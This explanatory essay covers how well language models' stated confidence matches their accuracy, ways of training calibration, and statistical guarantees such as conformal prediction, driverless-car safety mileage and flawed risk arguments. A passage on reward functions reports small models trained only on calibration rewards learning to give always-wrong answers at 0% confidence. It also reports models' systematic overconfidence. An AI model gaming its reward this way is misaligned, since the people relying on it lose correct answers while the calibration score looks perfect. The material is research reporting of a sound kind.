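A model can earn more by demanding higher confidence before it accepts a contract, even if it ranks the tasks no better. Suppose 50 of 100 contracts are solvable, and each success earns $1 while each failure loses $1. A model that accepts all 50 solvable contracts and 45 unsolvable ones makes $5. If it demands higher confidence and accepts 35 solvable contracts and 15 unsolvable ones, it makes $20. Even at the ninth contract, however, all the models tested gave an average chance of success above the true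 50%.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions fitted their stated estimates. A simple rule predicted nearly all the decisions: accept if the stated chance is above a threshold, which may depend on the money earned so far. At the threshold p, a rational agent with wealth w gains nothing on average by accepting or declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

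p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A threshold of 70% means that losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which explains how a small drop in stated confidence could produce a large drop in accepted contracts. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and that the inflated estimates caused the losses.

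The equation adds little support for that conclusion, because any thresholds between 0 and 1 produce a function u that rises with wealth, as a rational agent's should. The main evidence is that the models kept to their thresholds, but this is less surprising than it seems, since each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same short reply.

The third experiment used 499 real software faults. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, to fix each fault. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually fixing it. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about the task.

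The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on faults they went on to fix and slowly on those they failed to fix. Their AUC, the chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure, therefore rose at first but later fell below its starting value. Several of these models ranked their results much better when the researchers asked them to look back at the finished work. Except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on, all the OpenAI models got better at ranking their results as they worked. Models that reasoned before each step did no better overall than those that did not.

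### Estimates made after the work

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku) to predict their scores on tasks such as answering trivia questions and recognising hand-drawn sketches, then to estimate their scores afterwards. Both groups were overconfident at first. People usually correct their estimates somewhat after taking a test. Cash gives the example of people who predict 18 right answers, get 15 and then estimate 16. The chatbots did not make this correction and, if anything, became more overconfident.

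Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches but recognised fewer than one on average. Afterwards it estimated that it had recognised 14.4. ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5, about as many as the human participants, so at least one chatbot of the time could do the task. The researchers collected data over two years, and the overconfidence persisted through several versions of the models.

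Later models do not all follow this pattern. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) examined 200 wrong answers and found that confidence was generally lower after the model had attempted the problem than before. But after Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the problems, its calibration got much worse on logic and slightly worse on trivia.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions. An estimate of its risk of error can be useful at the end of a task even when earlier estimates are not. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on two sets of difficult web searches and an expert-level exam. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through a task, stated confidence and all the measures based on token probabilities had average AUCs of 0.60 or lower. At the end, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.85.

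Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction during a run. On one search benchmark, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Their confidence halfway through often concerned a line of search they later gave up. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the last step was 15 points higher on tasks the agents got right and 6 points lower on tasks they got wrong. The researchers therefore recommend restarting tasks that end with low confidence, which they found worked better than intervening partway through.

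The results may differ from those of the coding experiment because the tasks differ. A web-search agent that finds a page matching every clue has strong evidence that its answer is right, but an edited program may still fail tests the agent has not seen. On the web searches, a single stated confidence figure also beat every measure of agreement across eight runs for the two models on which Li and colleagues tried both. On the exam, a version of semantic entropy did better than the stated figure, but it required eight runs instead of one.

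### What a stated percentage measures

A confidence percentage that separates right answers from wrong ones is useful, but it may also reflect things other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The first prompt did not mention this choice.

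Kumaran tested four models without reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3) on multiple-choice questions. The models' stated confidence percentages predicted whether their answers were correct with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. The stated percentages predicted the later choice much better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUC of 0.20. For token probabilities, the difference was only 0.02. If stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, one might expect it to predict the later choice and correctness about equally well.

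This gap could arise even if confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict abstention well if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model later answered or abstained, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, confidence was also a better predictor of abstention than of correctness. In Gemma 4, altering the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

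A stated percentage therefore seems to measure partly how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Another possible explanation for the coding contracts result is that estimates and decisions matched because both reflected this readiness. If so, a system that used such a percentage to decide when to be cautious would be treating its inclination to act as evidence that acting was safe.

Token probabilities were the better measure in Kumaran's results, but in the tests by Li and colleagues, stated confidence at the end of a run did better. The token probability of a multiple-choice letter relates directly to the answer, whereas in a long search the token probabilities of a step also depend on how the agent words it.

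Measures of agreement have a different weakness. They miss errors that a model repeats every time. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions. It got 36% of them wrong, and more than half of those errors (21% of all questions) came with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

Confident errors may be about as stable under small disturbances as confident right answers. Okutomi added slight random noise to the inputs of three small open models and found that their activations moved about as far on questions that GPT-4.1-mini had got confidently wrong as on those it had got confidently right. Rewording a small set of questions gave the same result in the two models tested. The evidence is indirect, because the errors came from one model and the activations from others. If the result holds for a model's own errors, asking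 again or rephrasing the question would often return the same wrong answer, and the agreement would look like a reason to trust it.

When a prompt allowed GPT-4.1-mini to decline questions it could not responsibly answer, its confident errors fell from 21% to 3% of all questions, but its answer rate fell to 43%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 64% to 74%.

### Models tested in the second half of 2026

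Newer models can be far better calibrated, but this depends heavily on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on telling real portraits from generated ones. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence was 87.5%, but its accuracy was 58.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

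A version of the same model did much worse at predicting its success in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers set aside 13 that someone had already settled or that lacked a clear question. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine in less than three weeks of attempts.

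The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its estimates, was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by estimating 50% for every conjecture. Its estimates still helped to rank the conjectures, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUC is imprecise.

The list contained only conjectures that the model had rated highly. A calibrated forecaster would still pass such a test, because about 60% of the problems it rates at 60% should be solvable, however it chooses them. But the average gap might have been smaller if the list had included problems with low ratings.

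In November, *EarthRecord* (2026) found the opposite error, underconfidence. It tested agents on changes in land cover over four decades of satellite images, using some questions that required a calculation from recorded data and others that required a map. Claude Opus 5.5 was right much more often than its stated confidence implied. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind for Claude Fable 5 on a chart-reading quiz.

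| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 98% | 97% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89% | 97% | Sánchez |
| GPT-6 Astra | Land cover, calculation | 88% | 95% | *EarthRecord* |
| GPT-6 Astra | Land cover, map | 82% | 87% | *EarthRecord* |
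| Claude Opus 5.5 | Land cover, calculation | 71% | 94% | *EarthRecord* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Land cover, map | 63% | 79% | *EarthRecord* |

People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. They are most overconfident on difficult tests and can be underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a study whose plan was registered in advance, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a strong hard-easy effect in language models. The models' stated confidence changes less than their accuracy as tasks get harder, so it is most inflated where errors are most common.

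This makes a simple correction risky. Adding about 20 points to Claude Opus 5.5's figures would roughly fix its calibration on the land-cover questions, but that test doesn't show whether the same correction would work on a harder task. The ranking of answers was more stable. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78 on the land-cover questions. Both models were almost always right when they stated at least 90% confidence, though Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 2% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 45%. Gemini 3 Flash stated at least 90% confidence in 89% of its runs and was right in 85% of those.

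Which model is more cautious can depend on the task. In *NIBench* (2026), agents judged whether brain-imaging data supported a scientific claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were each right 73% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 of its errors and too cautious in 11, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22. But on the land-cover questions, Claude Opus 5.5 stated lower confidence than GPT-6 Astra.

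When a second model checks an answer, the checker's confidence needs calibrating too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had models look for five kinds of error in nearly 10,000 texts. GPT-6 Sol was the most accurate judge for three of the five, but it was more overconfident than cheaper models built only to choose from a fixed set of verdicts.

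### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Part of the overconfidence comes from training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, and that later training to follow instructions and please users makes their calibration worse. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned high rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

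An obvious remedy is to reward the model with a proper scoring rule, under which it does best by stating its true chance of being right. Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier reward is

−(c − y)²

If an answer has a true chance p of being right, a model that honestly states p as its confidence earns −p(1 − p) on average. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can raise its reward by changing p. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0%, earns 0, the highest possible reward. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right earns only −0.21 on average. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, and under it the honest attempt earns −0.61 on average.

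Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a model rewarded only for the accuracy of its stated confidence can learn to give wrong answers. They trained Qwen 2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics and reading questions. When rewarded only for correct answers, it got 95% of the easiest mathematics questions right. When trained with only the Brier or logarithmic reward, both of which score stated confidence, it got at most 0.03% of questions right on any data set. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, so a test of calibration alone would not detect this failure.

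In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that adds 1 for a correct answer to the Brier reward. More generally, with a weight k on the Brier part, the reward is

y − k(c − y)²

and its expected value for an honest statement is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this simplifies to p². It is positive whenever the model has any chance of being right, and it grows with that chance, so the model always does best by giving its best answer and stating its true confidence. With k = 2, the expected reward is negative whenever p is below 50%, and a wrong answer at 0% confidence pays better.

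| Reward | Honest attempt, 70% chance of being right | Honest attempt, 30% chance of being right | Certain error, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness + Brier (k = 1) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier (k = 2) | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding the flaw. The reward must be proper, and at a stated confidence close to 0%, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier reward alone doesn't meet this condition, because at 0% a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With k = 1 both earn 0, which meets the condition, but with k = 2 the right answer again earns −1, which doesn't.

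The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On reading questions with some of the source texts removed, a model rewarded for correctness alone had an accuracy of 21% on the hardest questions and 63% on the easiest. With k = 1, accuracy was 20% and 63%, and with k = 2 it fell to 10% and 53%. On one set of mathematics questions, k = 2 reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but on another it made little difference, so a flawed reward does not always lower accuracy much. On the second set, the model trained with k = 1 was well calibrated, and the one trained on correctness alone was overconfident.

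These models were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters, and a program could mark their answers as right or wrong, which is not possible for many tasks. Outsiders also have difficulty telling how well the largest developers calibrate their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results but no measure of calibration.

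## What past data can guarantee about future errors

A developer can measure a model's calibration on past cases, but that calibration may not last. Statisticians can use held-out cases to prove a limit on future errors, even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. These proofs assume that future cases resemble past ones, and most limit only the average error. Both limitations matter a great deal when harms are rare or fall on a few people.

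### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over decades. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

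Suppose a hospital's model gives a probability to each of several possible diagnoses, and the hospital wants to choose a set of diagnoses for each patient that misses the true one at most 10% of the time. It keeps 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses out of training and then follows three steps.

1. Score each held-out patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the true diagnosis got 70%, the score is 0.3, and if it got 5%, the score is 0.95. High scores mean bad surprises.
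2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, output every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient's possible diagnoses 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. In general, with n held-out cases and an error target α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

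k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The proof assumes that the 99 held-out patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival for these 100 people is equally likely. This is true if, for example, the hospital draws them all at random from the same population. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that score is no higher than the cut-off, that is, when it ranks among the lowest 90. The chance of this is 90%, and ties can only raise it.

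The proof does not depend on how good the model is, but the usefulness of the sets does. A model that gave each of ten diagnoses a 10% chance would score 0.9 on every patient, so the cut-off would be 0.9. Every set would then list all ten diagnoses, and the guarantee would hold even though the sets were useless.

Strict error targets need a lot of data. With 99 held-out patients and a 1% target, the cut-off is the largest of the 99 scores. For a stricter target, no held-out score is high enough, and the only safe set lists every diagnosis. With n held-out cases, the lowest useful target is therefore 1/(n + 1), so a target of one error in a million would require 999,999 cases.

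The 90% is also an average over the held-out samples the hospital might have drawn. Once it has drawn its 99 patients and fixed a cut-off, the true coverage will be above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a hospital that did everything right could easily end up with 86%. With 9,999 patients, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

### Bounding the size of errors

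Coverage treats every miss as equally bad. Conformal risk control extends the method to expected loss. It applies to a system with an adjustable level of caution, λ, where more caution never increases the loss in any case. Let B be the largest possible loss, α the highest acceptable average loss, and R(λ) the average loss on n held-out cases at caution level λ. The rule, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) sets out, is to choose the smallest λ for which

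n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

Consider again a model that screens patients for cancer. Missing an aggressive cancer has a loss of 10, missing a slow one has a loss of 2, and for now follow-up examinations cost nothing. The hospital accepts an average loss of 0.5 and has 99 held-out patients. Multiplying the condition by 100 gives

total held-out loss + 10 ≤ 50

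The hospital therefore lowers the score at which it orders follow-ups until the cancers it would have missed among the 99 patients add up to a loss of 40 or less. Missing four aggressive cancers would reach this limit, and so would missing three aggressive and five slow ones.

The extra 10 stands for the new patient, whose loss is not yet known, so the rule counts it as the largest possible loss. To see why this works, suppose the hospital knew all 100 losses. It could then choose the least cautious level at which they average at most 0.5, and by exchangeability the new patient's expected loss would also be at most 0.5. Counting the new patient's loss as 10 always leads to a level at least that cautious, and extra caution never increases the loss, so the limit still holds. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which every miss has a loss of 1. With α = 0.1, the rule then allows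 nine misses among 99 patients, which again puts the cut-off at the 90th smallest score.

Higher stakes require proportionally more data. Even if no held-out case causes a loss, the condition requires B/(n + 1) to be at most α. For a possible accident with a loss of 1,000,000 and an acceptable average loss of 1, a developer would need 999,999 held-out cases without a loss.

The assumption that caution never increases the loss is a serious restriction, since needless follow-ups are losses too. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. The paper restores the guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that level of caution or any higher one, but this can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a needless follow-up has a loss of 1. At the most cautious level, every healthy patient gets one, so the replacement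 loss for every healthy patient is at least 1 at every level. If 80% of patients are healthy, the average can't fall below 0.8, and a hospital that accepts an average loss of at most 0.5 can't use any level.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof uses the assumption only to establish stability. Stability means roughly that the loss on a case doesn't rise much when that case is left out of the data used to choose λ. Other rules for choosing λ that are stable in this sense also control risk, even where more caution can increase the loss.

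### A test on automated decisions

Messoudi and Mansar tested a method called Learn Then Test on programs that decide whether to allow a prompt or discard a document. For example, a model scores how likely each input is to be an attack, and the program allows the input if its score is below a cut-off. The budget is the largest acceptable share of bad inputs among those allowed. Some methods, including Learn Then Test, guarantee that the chosen cut-off is probably within budget, rather than guaranteeing an average over all the cut-offs one might have chosen.

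The researchers compared three ways to choose the cut-off. The simplest assumes the scores are accurate, so a 5% budget means a cut-off of 5%. The held-out method picks a cut-off that stayed within budget on held-out data. Learn Then Test accepts a cut-off only if the held-out results would be unlikely for a system over budget. If a cut-off lets through 100 held-out inputs and the budget is 5%, the held-out method allows five errors. Learn Then Test, set to accept an over-budget cut-off at most 10% of the time, allows only one, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would make two or fewer errors about 12% of the time, which is above the 10% limit.

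| How the program chose the cut-off | Over budget on new test data | Largest excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at face value | 42% | 73 |
| Within budget on held-out data | 52% | 9 |
| Learn Then Test | 8% | 3 |

The held-out method went over budget about half the time because it leaves no margin for variation between samples. A cut-off that just met the budget on one sample is about as likely to miss it as to meet it on the next. Learn Then Test was safer largely because it certified no cut-off in 129 of 282 combinations of model, data set and budget. With a 5% budget, it certified one in only 10 of 47 combinations. Without a certified cut-off, the program has to block every prompt or keep every document.

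### Good coverage overall, poor coverage for some

Suppose a set contains the true diagnosis for 95% of nine tenths of the patients, but for only 45% of the rest. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

so the conformal guarantee holds, although the sets miss the true diagnosis more often than not for one patient in ten. Multicalibration addresses the same weakness in stated probabilities.

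Ideally, each patient would have their own 90% guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that this is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. *A Gentle Introduction* attributes the result to earlier work by Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

The reason is that no finite sample contains enough people exactly like any one patient. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every individual, whatever the world is like. Consider a patient described by continuous measurements, such as exact weight and blood pressure, so that no held-out patient matches exactly. Now suppose a second world differs only in that everyone within a tiny range of this patient's measurements has a diagnosis that is extremely unlikely according to the model. If the range is small enough, the held-out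 sample will almost certainly include nobody from it, so the method will have the same data and produce the same sets in both worlds. To meet its guarantee in the second world, it has to include the unlikely diagnosis about 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis, however unlikely, so each has to appear in about 90% of the sets for this patient, which makes the sets useless.

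The proof relies on a strange second world, which a doctor could reasonably rule out by assuming that patients with nearly the same measurements have similar risks. But conformal prediction was meant to avoid assumptions of this kind, and no data set can confirm this one at very fine scales.

Guarantees for groups are more realistic. If the hospital names the groups in advance, it can compute a separate cut-off for each one, and the proof holds within each group, but this requires held-out patients from every group. The hospital could instead set the overall error target at 1% to protect every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups nobody has thought of. Even if all the errors fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most 10%. But the sets would be much larger for everyone. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes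 that individual guarantees remain hard to obtain, even in relaxed forms. It also describes work that gets approximate ones by assuming, for example, that the scores come from a mixture of a few distributions.

### When new cases differ from old ones

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose 80% of the held-out patients are under 65, and the cut-off covers 95% of these younger patients and 70% of the older ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At a clinic where only 20% of the patients are under 65, the same cut-off gives coverage of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. The staff could not tell from the sets alone that coverage had fallen.

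Statisticians can correct for this kind of shift by weighting the held-out cases. Younger patients are a quarter as common at the clinic as in the held-out data, and older ones are four times as common, so each younger patient counts as 0.25 and each older one as 4. The cut-off then moves up until the weighted coverage is 90%. The correction relies on knowing these ratios and on older patients at the clinic resembling older patients in the held-out data. It also makes the cut-off less certain, because it concentrates the weight on fewer patients. If there are 99 held-out patients, about 20 of them now carry 80% of the weight. Weighting can't help with a kind of case missing from the held-out data, such as images from a new scanner.

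An adaptive version makes no assumption about the shift, but it has to learn the true answer after each prediction. It replaces the fixed target α with a working target α_t that changes at every step:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

where e_t is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working target by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. These changes balance only if one set in ten misses. The working target can't drift far, because below 0% the set includes every answer and cannot miss, and above 100% it is empty and must miss. After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is therefore within one point of 10%, whatever the data did.

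A guarantee about the long-run average error rate still allows a burst of errors just after the data shift, since the method adjusts only after mistakes happen. The method works best where outcomes are known quickly, as in weather forecasting, and a single error does little harm.

### No harm so far

For serious harms, developers often have no failures to count. Suppose a company tries an AI system on 3,000 tasks and sees no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

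(1 − p)^3000

This equals about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000. With any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely, so 1 in 1,000 is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For n trials, the limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. If people then use the system a million times, the clean test is still compatible with 1,000 serious harms.

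The limit means that a system with an error rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. It also does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, since that chance depends on how likely different rates were before the test.

One harm in 3,000 tasks raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the company would need about 4,740 tasks in total, with only that one harm, to get back to 1 in 1,000. It would need three million tasks with no harm to show a rate below one in a million. Messoudi and Mansar's minimum sample size for Learn Then Test comes from the same equation, with 10% in place of 5%. Even with no errors, certifying a 5% budget takes at least 45 allowed cases, and certifying a 0.1% budget takes at least 2,302.

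### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

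The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes a perfect record. If a fleet's death rate really were 1.09 per 100 million miles, estimating it to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A safer fleet would have to drive even further. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

That project became Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from the crash reductions Waymo has published.

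| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

The reduction in serious injuries is too large to be luck. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it could not yet get a police report, but even ten more serious ones would leave a reduction of nearly 80%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that also found fewer crashes. The researchers went through the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, they found 68% fewer such crashes than for human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They could not make this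 comparison for other companies, which don't publish their driverless mileage.

Waymo's mileage is too low to establish whether its fleet kills fewer people than human drivers would, although the drop in serious injuries makes this likely. The total of 271.3 million miles is just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum, and the record is not free of deaths. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, apparently none of them the Waymo's fault. One happened in August, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. If the other two count regardless of fault, as they would in the human figures, the 95% upper limit is 6.3 deaths per 271.3 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo also says that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically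 significant comparison of deaths.

All these calculations assume that the future fleet will be like the past one. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the mileage argument requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Waymo pools miles from many software versions, since splitting them up would leave too few for each. Its use is changing too. Waymo says that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, but in July 2026 Waymo announced that it was preparing to launch driverless cars in Denver, where it snows every winter. It was also adapting its system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The 271.3 million miles are still relevant in Denver, but the formula can't give the amount of reassurance they provide there. (Whether driverless cars stop repeating particular errors is a separate question, which a later section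 takes up.)

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Where a test would take too long, analysts calculate small risks from theory, or combine many component estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

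P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

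Estimating the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make large mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15 megatons because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

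Particle colliders provide the most detailed case. In 1999, physicists estimated that the collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing "strange matter" that could destroy the Earth. Their calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate. The argument did contain a flaw. The physicists took the survival of planets and stars through natural collisions as evidence of safety, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their estimate was lower, at under one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger risk, but it showed that experts could miss a serious gap in an important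 safety argument.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even smaller figure from a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the reasoning were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion. The chance of a disaster that the flawed reasoning had missed would then be 10⁻²⁴, which is ten thousand trillion times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ as the actual chance of a disaster.

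The same formula applies to guarantees for AI systems, where A now stands for "the new cases resemble the old ones". Suppose a developer's tests imply a 1 in a million chance of serious harm per use. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the tests were unrepresentative, in which case the rate is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of serious harm per use is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the tests were unrepresentative.

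One objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be far higher and almost no lower. Another objection is that, by this reasoning, no action would be allowed, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that without a plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out.

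The weakest part of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to give it for the Large Hadron Collider. Their formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for producing a better one.

Independent arguments can make the problem much smaller. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is also 1 in 1,000, the doubt adds only one in a billion to the risk. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider follows this pattern. Its first argument is that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes, which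 would have been slowed and trapped by matter. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

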